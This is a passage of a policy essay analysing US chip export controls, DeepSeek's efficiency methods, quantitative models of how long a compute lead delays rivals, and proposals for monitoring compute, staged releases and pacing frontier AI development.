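Chip rules can still restrict the wrong property of a chip. The H20 met the US limits on processing performance but had 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the common version of the H100. Generating long answers depends heavily on memory, so rules written to slow training let through a chip well suited to running reasoning models. That is a reason to revise the thresholds when the technology changes. Caputo recommends that regulators keep monitoring compute, including the compute used to run models, alongside data and new algorithms.

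### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the controls are self-defeating because they help China's chip industry. In May 2025 he called them "a failure" that had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to speed up, Fortune (2025) reported. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, also argues that when American companies can't sell to China, Chinese chipmakers have a stronger reason to replace them and a larger market to sell to.

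Huang repeated the argument to two House committees on December 1, 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, reports that Huang's written statement opposed tighter controls. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he warned that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected home market where it could grow and spread its standards, and he compared this to what he sees as America's mistake with 5G mobile networks.

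Released methods and weights make this more plausible because they let weaker chips do more. Tao notes that vLLM Ascend, a free software project for running models on Huawei's chips, already supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An analyst quoted in the same piece expects a long halt in shipments of Nvidia's H200 to push Chinese companies toward domestic chips, though mostly for running models. Xiang names the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, as a remaining bottleneck for Chinese factories.

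A milder version of Huang's claim has independent support. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, concludes that the controls "clearly accelerated" China's drive for self-reliance. But *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, also from CSIS, traces that drive to a 2006 plan that explicitly called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. Naura, a maker of chipmaking equipment, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the controls began.

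China's government also protects Huawei's market with its own restrictions. Nvidia has told investors that Chinese restrictions kept it from selling all the H200s for which it had US licences. Even if the US dropped its controls, China could still steer buyers to domestic chips, so Huang's alternative, a Chinese AI industry built on American hardware, may not be achievable.

Huang has an obvious interest, since he has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes selling powerful chips to China at all, and he has an interest too, because his company has Chinese competitors. Huang's statement to a Senate committee two days after the House interview matters more than either man's interest. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he says that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. That is hard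 to reconcile with the view that clever methods have made chip limits unimportant.

### The claim that controls backfire

Villasenor even thinks the controls may be accelerating China's progress, because "scarcity fosters innovation." He argues that engineers with plenty of chips feel less pressure to use them well, while DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not get to the top by adding more hardware. He expects that when China eventually makes its own leading-edge chips, it will have both the chips and the efficient methods. He makes part of this argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost figures proving accurate.

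This view is true only if the methods laboratories develop because compute is scarce more than make up for the compute they lose. If controls leave a laboratory with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had, then to come out ahead it must find methods more than four times as efficient as those it would have found anyway. Evidence that Chinese laboratories publish good efficiency research isn't enough to show this.

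Abiri cites what he calls a comprehensive study of thirty semiconductor companies, and takes it to suggest that controls strengthened the companies they affected. The study is CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, which Andreas Schumacher published in November 2024. The thirty companies are those in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, all from the United States and allied countries. Schumacher asked whether losing Chinese customers had hurt their research. The study contains no evidence about Chinese chipmakers or anyone who trains AI models.

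He used what managers said in earnings calls to sort the companies into three groups: those affected by the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, those affected by the October 2022 controls, and those affected by neither. Two companies were in both affected groups. He then compared research spending and patent filings in the two years before and after each measure. After 2019, research spending rose by about 30% at both affected and unaffected companies, while patent filings rose by 21% at the affected companies and 12% at the unaffected ones. After 2022, research spending rose by 68% at the affected companies and 27% at the others. He had no patent figures for the later period, because applications take 18 months to appear.

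The companies affected by the 2022 controls sold chips and equipment for AI data centres, just as demand for these surged. Schumacher suggests that this demand, along with government subsidies, may explain the 68%. He also took the index as it stood in September 2024, so his sample excludes any company that had done badly enough to drop out. The study is decent evidence that the controls did not quickly damage American research, which counts against the common complaint that they starve American companies of research money. But it provides no useful evidence on whether scarcity makes model developers more inventive.

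CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, mentions a study that is more relevant because it covered Chinese companies. The study reportedly found that controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019 led technology manufacturers to produce "more high-quality innovations". However, those controls were earlier and applied to other goods, and the finding concerns manufacturers rather than AI laboratories.

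The most direct evidence comes from Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms related to saving compute, such as "quantization" and "GPU-hours", and sorted the papers into six topics. For each topic and quarter q they calculated

(CN_q − US_q) − (CN_2022Q3 − US_2022Q3)

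where CN and US are the Chinese and American counts, and the third quarter of 2022 is the last before the October controls. The measure rose in areas including model compression and cheaper inference, so Chinese efficiency research did grow relative to American research after the controls.

The measure uses counts rather than shares, so it can rise even when neither country changes its priorities. If a tenth of AI papers in each country concern efficiency, and China goes from 5,000 AI papers a quarter to 10,000 while the United States stays at 5,000, the measure rises from 0 to 500. China's output of AI papers did grow quickly over these years. The measure also counts each author separately, which gives large teams more weight, and only one of its six topics is specifically about the compute used in training.

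Jin and colleagues also studied forks, the copies that programmers make of a public code repository to work on it. In the weeks around four US policy events, forks of repositories related to language models rose by 0.143 per repository per week among programmers they classed as Chinese, and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. But they assigned forks to countries by time of day, counting 18 hours as Chinese and six as American, so the "Chinese" group must include many people elsewhere. One of the events was on December 2, 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 within the next five weeks. Even taken at face value, more forks would show that people were using open code, not that they were inventing better methods. The results show only associations, as the study itself acknowledges.

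Efficiency was already rising quickly before the chip controls began in October 2022, which counts against the backfire claim. The 44-fold gain in image classification came entirely before then, as did most of the period covered by the threefold estimate for language models. Scarcity was not new either. Gupta and colleagues observe that American university laboratories economize in much the same way as Chinese companies, because they can't get enough good chips either. This supports the idea that scarcity encourages thrift, but it also means that many researchers were economizing without export controls.

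Companies with plenty of compute also have strong reasons to save it. Halving the compute for a $100 million training run saves $50 million or lets the company train a stronger model for the same money. Two such companies, Google and Microsoft, developed bfloat16 and DeepSpeed respectively. Villasenor's contrast between inventive Chinese engineers and wasteful American ones may partly reflect who publishes, because DeepSeek described its savings in detail while American laboratories often don't publish theirs.

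DeepSeek-V3 only partly fits the backfire claim. Its workarounds for the H800's slow connections mostly recovered speed that an unrestricted chip would have had. Most of its saving over Llama came from the mixture-of-experts design, which predates the controls.

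## The view that whoever has more chips gains as much from a released method

When a laboratory publishes a method, all its competitors can use it, but the richer ones can apply it to more chips. Defenders of chip controls made this argument when DeepSeek's releases seemed to show that chips no longer mattered much. Pilz and colleagues had put the same reasoning into a simple model more than a year earlier.

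### Why a lead can last while capabilities spread

The model starts with a developer that spends i dollars on compute. The price of hardware determines how many operations, b, the money buys, and the available training methods determine what performance, p, those operations produce:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Chips get cheaper and training methods get better over time. Each improvement normally has both an access effect (the same performance for less money) and a performance effect (more performance for the same money).

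Suppose that a model gains capability X once its performance passes a certain level. The largest investors reach X first because they spend the most. As training becomes more efficient, a company with a moderate budget reaches it too, and eventually so does a university group. By then the largest investors may have reached another capability, Y, that nobody else can afford. Capabilities can therefore spread quickly while the largest investors keep their lead, although people arguing about DeepSeek often treat evidence of one as evidence against the other.

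The simple version assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better hardware and methods, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. None of these assumptions is quite true. Chip controls violate the second by design, since a restricted laboratory may know all the same methods but gets fewer operations for its money. Open weights violate the third, since a small group can use a model it could never have trained.

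### How long the laggard takes

If a rival has 1/G of the leader's compute and efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, the rival needs its effective compute to grow G-fold to match the leader's present model. That takes

t = ln G / ln g years.

A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 2.1 years to reach the leader's current effective compute if efficiency triples each year, and 1.3 years if it rises sixfold each year. If the rival can also triple its physical compute each year, its effective compute grows 18-fold annually in the sixfold case, and it needs less than ten months. A tenfold gap in compute can therefore mean a capability lag of well under two years.

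The time needed to close a gap grows with the logarithm of its size, so a hundredfold gap takes only twice as long to close as a tenfold one. Some people expect the gap to grow. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that, by one estimate, the United States would produce 43 to 111 times as much AI chip capacity as Huawei in 2026. Even if the leader had a hundred times the rival's compute, the rival would match the leader's present model in 2.6 years at sixfold annual growth.

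As in the earlier example, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage if both sides adopt every new method, but dangerous capabilities still spread. If the leader's present model can help a novice make a pathogen, the rival's will be able to in one or two years, however far ahead the leader is by then. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, expect such capabilities to spread even if the leaders never share their models. They want governments to use the time between discovery and spread, which they call the critical period. Leading companies would test their models and warn governments of what they found. The companies could also build defences, for example by finding and fixing software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.

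Whether a lead helps with defence depends on the field. In cybersecurity, the leader can use a better model or run many more copies of it. In biology, as Pilz and colleagues point out, even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model had helped to design. Some dangerous models may also not need much compute. The first AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, or roughly 70 hours on one chip of the kind assumed earlier, so a lead in chips would not have kept such a model out of others' reach for long.

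### What publication does to the gap

The effect of publishing a method depends on who was already using it. Suppose a method makes training five times as efficient and both sides can use it fully once it is public.

| Who used the method before | Leader's compute ÷ rival's | Gap in effective compute before publication | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the leader | 10 | 50 | 10 |
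| Only the leader | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Only the rival | 10 | 2 | 10 |

Publishing a method removes the part of a lead that came from secrecy, but not the part that came from chips. A tenfold lead in effective compute can shrink to twofold only if the leader had no more than twice the rival's chips. In the bottom row, the rival falls further behind by publishing, because its method had nearly made up for its lack of chips and the leader now has that method too.

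DeepSeek's methods probably belong in more than one row. In *DeepSeek*, his April 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Allen said that American companies already understood some of the methods but had not disclosed them, while others were new. He did not say which were which. Publishing the new methods helped everyone, including the leading American companies, while publishing the others helped only those who had not yet worked them out. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell how large each group is, or how much of the leaders' advantage still depends on secrecy.

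RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) applies the same reasoning to policy. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have hundreds of thousands of advanced chips and can use DeepSeek's discoveries to train stronger models, unless they had already made the same discoveries privately. Heim co-wrote both this commentary and the original model, so their agreement is not independent support.

Amodei went further and denied that American companies needed DeepSeek's methods at all. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell about fourfold a year. He also reckoned that American models from the previous year were about twofold better than V3 in terms of compute, so a Chinese model that cost an eighth as much as those models would be on trend. V3's final run cost $5.6 million, which is an eighth of about $45 million.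 Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's", so V3 cost roughly what he would have expected. He predicted that American companies would soon reach similar costs through their own work.

The exact cost of Sonnet is not public, and the twofold adjustment is Amodei's own guess, so the calculation is only a rough check. It fits the comparison with Llama, where an older design idea accounted for most of V3's saving. But if V3 was an ordinary point on the trend, the cost of a given capability was already falling about fourfold a year without any breakthrough, and at that rate a tenfold gap takes 1.7 years to cross.

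### When the same compute gap matters less

The gap in what models can do can shrink even when the ratio of effective compute stays constant. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then better methods have barely helped the leaders, though they still help someone at 90%. Where performance has a ceiling like this, the access effect continues while the performance effect fades, so the laggards catch up.

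Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that something similar happens to language models in general. They use a standard formula for pretraining loss,

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is effective compute and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of training can beat. With 10²⁶ FLOP the loss is 0.100 above the floor, and with 10²⁵ it is 0.143, a difference of 0.043. After efficiency has risen a hundredfold for both, the difference is only 0.021, though the compute gap is still tenfold. They also consider a leader that increases its spending about 3.6-fold every year while a "meek" developer spends $1,000 forever. The difference in loss grows at first, but with their numbers it peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks toward zero.

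Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same group, that whether a tiny difference in loss matters depends on what people value. They prove that the gap on any measure with an upper limit eventually vanishes, even if the leader's compute grows exponentially faster. For well-behaved measures without a limit, the gap vanishes only if the measure grows with compute C more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow.

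The same relative advantage in accuracy can matter little or a lot, depending on the task. In the simplest version of the theory, errors fall in proportion to the part of the loss above its floor, so a model with ten times the compute makes about 30% fewer errors. If the weaker model gets 1% of a test's questions wrong, the stronger one gets 0.7% wrong, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. But suppose both models improve until they fail at 0.1% and 0.07% of the steps in a long task that a single mistake would ruin. Over 1,000 steps, the weaker model succeeds 37% of the time and the stronger one 50%. Someone who wants ever longer tasks done reliably will keep paying for the better model.

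In direct competition, such as share trading or a lawsuit, being slightly better than the opponent can also be worth a great deal, however good both sides are. Military competition is probably more like this than like reading digits, so planners who care about relative strength have less reason to expect diminishing returns to make chips unimportant.

The convergence argument has other weaknesses, some of which Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. Their formula describes how well a model predicts a fixed body of human text, and they are unsure whether it applies to models that learn from their own attempts or from synthetic data. This is a serious limitation because reinforcement learning is now a large part of training. Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models sold for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best had moved closer to the overall leader. But when they used model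 size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or seemed to grow.

A laggard can also catch up because the leader slows down or stops. If the leader stops buying chips but still adopts new methods, the gap closes only as fast as the rival adds compute. If it stops training stronger models, perhaps because it thinks the next one would be too dangerous, a rival with a tenth of the compute catches up in 1.3 to 2.1 years and can then overtake it. Pilz and colleagues think leading companies could pause together while few others can train such models. But the access effect lets more developers train them every year, so a long pause would need strict oversight of compute worldwide.

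So far the leaders have increased their spending. OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on training GPT-4 in 2023, about 20 times what GPT-3 cost in 2020. Spending that grows this quickly widens the gap with anyone on a fixed budget, so the model's assumption of constant spending understates the leaders' advantage.

### Inventing and copying with a tenth of the compute

A laboratory with few chips could still keep up if it found better methods than its rivals or copied theirs faster than they copied its own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines both possibilities. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. To offset that gap, inventing or copying methods would have to help the poorer side far more than the richer one.

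A shortage of compute gives poorer laboratories a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, whereas a company about to start a very large training run may prefer a method it trusts. But laboratories also need compute to find new methods, and most of their compute spending goes on experiments, including tests of whether an idea still works in larger models. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Some new methods also save a larger share of compute in larger training runs.

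The track record also supports this view. OpenAI and Google developed reasoning models, the scaling laws that relate compute to performance, and modern language models based on the Transformer. RAND argues that if having less compute led to better innovation, small start-ups would be leading the field. But start-ups are also short of staff and data, which weakens this argument. The track record is not decisive either, because some of OpenAI's and Google's inventions may not have needed much compute, as Epoch AI concedes. DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO show that a laboratory with fewer chips can make important discoveries, but there is no good evidence that such laboratories make them so much faster that they make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

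Copying looks more promising, because it spares the follower some research. Just learning that something is possible can help. Academics came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, before DeepMind had published the details. But a follower that understood a new method on the day it came out would still need to train a model with it, which might take three months, while the leader kept working. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently still have to do their own research.

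Epoch AI adds that knowledge flows both ways. Large companies read the academic literature and study open models, and researchers move in both directions between these companies and poorer institutions. This argument probably understates how much leaks help the laggards if the leaders have more secrets. But according to the earlier table, even perfect copying would only narrow the rival's gap from fiftyfold to tenfold if the leader had ten times the chips.

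Epoch AI finds that distillation helps poorer laboratories more and guesses that it narrows the gap several-fold. Distillation uses the leader's outputs rather than its methods, and a leader can reduce the benefit by restricting access to its best models. Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably cannot make up for having a tenth of the compute, but the evidence is patchy, and it does not rule out an exception after a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

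### Why cheaper training can increase spending on chips

After DeepSeek's R1 appeared, Amodei argued that AI companies would spend the savings from more efficient training on better models. In his illustration, a $10 million model solves 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. If a new method halves those costs, he expects a company with $100 million to spend it all on a model that solves more than 60%, because the extra ability is worth so much. Many investors had concluded from R1 that companies would need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%.

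Others, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it. In an essay published in the weeks after R1's release, Epoch AI agreed with the prediction but not with the analogy. Using water more efficiently has often increased total use, for example, while more fuel-efficient cars have mostly saved fuel. The outcome depends on how strongly demand responds. If a new method halves the compute needed for each unit of AI work and customers then want three times as much work, total compute rises by half. If they want only one and a half times as much, total compute falls by a quarter.

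Spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold during the deep-learning era, even though training kept getting more efficient. In December 2025, almost a year after R1's release, Allen told a Senate subcommittee that five American companies alone were expected to invest more than $450 billion in AI in 2026 (*China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). Better methods therefore don't always reduce spending on chips, but these figures don't show that better methods caused the increase, since spending might have grown anyway.

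If efficiency does raise demand for chips, an American company can buy more of them, while a Chinese laboratory restricted by chip controls may be unable to, even though it has the same incentive. A method that the Chinese laboratory published itself could therefore widen the gap in chips between the two.

The effect could also reverse. Spending on computers rose to about 1% of GDP by 2000, but then that share fell even though computers kept getting cheaper, perhaps because most people who wanted one already had one. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this decline if it can take over a large share of human work. If AI stalls at roughly the level of chatbots, better methods would eventually reduce spending on chips, and a restricted laboratory would lose less by being unable to buy more.

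## The view that chip controls buy a limited time, and what to do with it

People who hold a third view of chip controls start from the fact that a country can keep its lead in chips while the capabilities it was worried about spread anyway. They think the controls delay a rival without stopping it, and that the delay shrinks as training methods improve. How useful the delay is depends on who has to wait and what everyone else does in the meantime.

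### Why the window closes

Barnett makes a far-reaching version of this argument, concerned less with China than with whether governments could still halt AI development if they decided they had to. He imagines an agreement under which states ban training runs above a compute threshold and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Export controls on chipmaking equipment would help, because inspectors can track new chips more easily if they come from a few factories. Scher and Thiergart add that controls on the chips themselves mean fewer governments would have to take part.

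Better methods undermine such an agreement gradually. As a dangerous model takes less compute to train, governments have to keep lowering the threshold. Eventually someone can train the model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. In Barnett's extreme case, a single consumer graphics chip is enough, and he thinks rules based on compute would probably be unworkable by then. He thinks algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, but that governments could, with difficulty, find chips they had lost track of.

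He doesn't estimate how long this will take, but we can estimate it roughly. Eight chips of the kind assumed earlier can do about 10²³ FLOP in a year. Suppose training a dangerous model with today's methods would take 10²⁷ FLOP, or ten thousand times as much.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Eight chips are enough after | A hundred such clusters together are enough after |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |
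| 6× | 5.1 years | 2.6 years |
| 10× | 4.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 60× | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |

The last column is for distributed training, in which separate clusters train one model together, and leaves out the time lost to slow connections between them. Scher and Thiergart expect anyone evading a ban to train this way, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

The 10²⁷ figure is invented, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, the window would be only 1.3 years longer with efficiency improving sixfold a year. A bigger problem is that eight chips may not have enough memory to train such a model at all. If some efficiency gains appear only in large training runs, small clusters will miss them and the window will stay open longer.

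Chip controls could buy much less time if someone released or stole a dangerous model that had already been trained, because governments would then have to monitor every cluster that could run it, including those with only a few chips. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to stop developers from training dangerous models.

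Barnett admits that nobody can say where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early. Someone who doubts the danger could conclude from the same uncertainty that governments should wait, because they might otherwise spend years restricting harmless models. That objection is stronger against a halt than against Barnett's current recommendations, which are mostly to track chips, develop ways to monitor them and keep chip production concentrated.

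### Small models

For some kinds of harm, the time that chip controls buy has probably run out already. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) studied models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which people can increasingly run on consumer hardware. It used the scores of over 5,000 open models on six benchmarks and found that the model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

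Puri, who works at RAND, then estimated the compute that an attacker would need for disinformation, phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes. He based the scale of each campaign on a real case, such as an automated campaign around the Brexit vote that produced 50,000 to 100,000 posts. Ten Nvidia V100s, older chips that US export rules don't cover, would provide more compute than his highest estimate for any campaign. An attacker could buy all ten second-hand for a few thousand dollars.

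Governments can't solve this by lowering the threshold, because a limit strict enough to stop the harmful campaigns would also block legitimate work. Puri also measured ordinary uses of AI, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing customer-service calls, and each needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. With the compute for a single biomedical experiment, an attacker could generate hundreds of millions of fake images, voice clips or pieces of text.

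The study gives better evidence about what attackers can afford than about what small models can do. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved models of this size could carry out the campaigns, and that developers may have tuned models to do well on the benchmarks. But he cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive about politics than a human control group. He consulted many of his sources in May 2025, so today's small models are probably more capable than the ones he describes.

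Puri's tenfold figure measures how quickly the compute needed to run finished models falls. It doesn't measure training efficiency, because a developer can train a small model with a great deal of compute or distil it from a large one. Chip controls can do little to slow that fall once the weights are public. Puri accepts that they still help against threats that grow with the number of chips, such as mass surveillance or swarms of automated drones.

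### Who has to wait

Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who can't get something similar another way. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign equivalent, but the volunteers and small organizations that maintain much of the world's software often can't. Withholding the model may therefore delay defenders more than the attackers it is aimed at.

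He models this with a random waiting time T until a group obtains an adequate substitute. T follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, so

Pr(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

and the average wait is 1/λ years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. Commey sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. These are assumed values, which he chose to illustrate the model.

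| Group | λ | Average wait | Access within a year if the developer withholds the weights | Added by immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | near 0 | very long | near 0% | nearly 100 points |

With these rates, defenders wait an average of four and a half months longer than sophisticated adversaries, and release helps defenders more. But it helps opportunistic attackers most, because they had almost no chance of finding a substitute. Whether sophisticated adversaries or defenders gain more depends on the rates. With rates of 0.2 for the adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 82 points for the adversaries and only 22 for defenders.

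Commey also compared four policies over 2,048 combinations of assumptions: permanent control, a head start for selected defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost none. Each policy was best under some combinations. Permanent control was best in 18% of them, but that share varied between 8% and 32% when he narrowed or widened the ranges of his assumptions. The model is useful for working out what a government should measure before choosing a policy, but much less useful for making the choice.

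The exponential distribution also fits a closing window poorly, because it implies that an adversary who has spent three years looking for a substitute is no closer to finding one than an adversary who started yesterday. If training gets several times cheaper each year, λ should rise over time. The model also treats the waiting times as independent, although a single foreign release could give adversaries and defenders the same AI model on the same day.

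Commey's model is about weights, and he doesn't apply it to training methods. Extending it to methods requires another step, because a laboratory that wants to train a strong model needs both the method and enough chips, and has to wait for whichever comes later. Suppose the waits are independent and exponential, with an average of one year for the method and four for the chips. The average wait for both is then

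1 + 4 − 1/(1 + 0.25) = 4.2 years.

If chips take four years on average, publishing the method cuts the wait only to 4.0 years. If chips take one year on average and the method takes four, publication cuts the wait from 4.2 years to one. On this reasoning, secrecy about methods mostly delays actors that already have chips, and chip controls mostly delay actors that already know the methods. But this calculation understates the effect of publishing an efficient method, because such a method also reduces the number of chips a laboratory has to wait for.

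### Building defences during the delay

The least controversial use of the time is to build defences, as Heim and Pilz recommend. Besides software patching, Puri suggests models that detect cloned voices, better media literacy and tighter control over laboratory materials, since someone with the design of a virus still needs the materials to make it. These measures work whether an attacker's model came from a published method, downloaded weights or distillation, and they keep working after the delay ends.

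The best objection is that defence can be much harder than attack, as with the toxic agent mentioned earlier. Puri adds that a government would have to produce a vaccine and then get it to a whole population. Many companies also lack the staff and money to install defences that already exist. A longer delay doesn't help them much unless somebody pays for the work.

Governments could also use the time to prepare for an agreement. Most of the verification techniques that Scher and Thiergart examined would take years of research. One of the more promising is a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check what the chip was doing. They thought engineers could probably design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. That would leave a comfortable margin in a five-year window but almost none in a window of 2.2 years.

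### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives selected defenders a model before anyone else. Commey calculates the chance that they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the adversaries' rate and τ is the length of the head start in years. In his baseline, μ is 2.5, so defenders need just under five months on average. A three-month head start then succeeds 42% of the time and a year's head start 70%. Even an unlimited one would succeed only 72% of the time, because adversaries sometimes get there first.

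If defenders need two years on average and adversaries only three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time, and extending it makes almost no difference. So a government that wants staged release to work may do better by helping defenders move faster than by asking for a longer head start.

Someone also has to choose the defenders, and a selective programme is most likely to leave out independent maintainers, who know their own software and local conditions in ways that a few large security teams don't. A laboratory could also stage the release of a training method, but that would probably achieve less, because a defender can search for software flaws with a finished model, whereas a method is of little immediate use without the chips and data to train one.

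### Keeping methods secret

Laboratories can also slow the spread by not publishing their methods. Anthropic's treatment of METR's assessment is a recent example, and the withheld information bears directly on how much time chip controls buy. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The speed-up estimate ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

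METR didn't measure training efficiency itself. But if efficiency everywhere began to improve at twice the old pace, a sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold, and the 5.1 years in the earlier table would shrink to about two and a half. Governments therefore have good reason to check the finding.

Outsiders can't properly judge whether AI R&D is likely to keep accelerating, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help them judge this. METR had the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Outsiders have the same difficulty with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on a private version of the company's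 August risk report. In that review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. She said the information was commercially sensitive and likely to accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that reasons for not publishing something do not justify hiding it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

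Outsiders can't tell how much the redactions serve safety and how much they serve Anthropic's business, since either motive would lead the company to withhold much the same material. But Byrne has the better argument about access. Rivals would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless it leaked, and a government that sets compute thresholds needs to know how quickly methods are improving. Anthropic can also disclose some information publicly. On the day of the two letters, Kaplan published the company's pretraining loss over time, which reveals something about its progress without explaining how it was made.

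Secrecy also harms science. If DeepSeek had kept GRPO and latent attention to itself, university groups with few chips would have had to work out the methods themselves or do without them, and outside researchers would have had less information for judging how the models worked. American companies can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing such methods, and their own secrecy delays rivals only until someone else finds and publishes the same method.

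### Limiting research

Barnett goes further and argues that governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would have to restrict some of the research itself, ideally only work that increases general capabilities or makes distributed training easier. Inspectors could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

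Barnett himself raises serious problems with enforcement. Researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and a state could not easily prove that it had no classified programme. If AI systems can do the research, watching human researchers will achieve much less, and METR's findings suggest that AI systems are getting closer to being able to do it. Governments would also need the legal power to restrict the research.

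Even a well-enforced limit on releasing efficient training methods would be hard to target at harmful uses. A method that makes general-purpose training cheaper also makes it cheaper for a hospital to train a diagnostic model or for a security company to train one that finds software flaws. Defenders with small budgets would lose some of the methods that might have let them keep up with better-funded attackers.

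A milder approach is to slow down the companies at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on preventing the risks to keep up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation, including, by White's account, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and observes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

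Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies cut the share of their chip use that goes to capabilities research, in one example from 66% to 20%, and keep logs that outsiders could check. They admit that the basic version could not withstand determined cheating, but they think that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as capabilities research, and efficiency research is hard to classify because it also makes safety research and ordinary use cheaper.

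Slowing AI development uses up the lead that chip controls help create. Suppose the leader has ten times its rival's effective compute and lets its own grow only threefold a year, while the rival's grows sixfold. The rival catches up after 3.3 years. If the leader started with only twice as much, the rival would catch up after one year. Someone who wants American companies to slow down without waiting for an agreement with China therefore has a reason to want tight chip controls as well.

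## How fast other groups reproduced and reused the methods

How long chip controls hold back AI capability depends partly on how soon other groups can use a published method. DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 is a good test because many groups immediately tried to reproduce its training. They had to supply the practice questions and training software that DeepSeek had not released.

### The first eight weeks after R1

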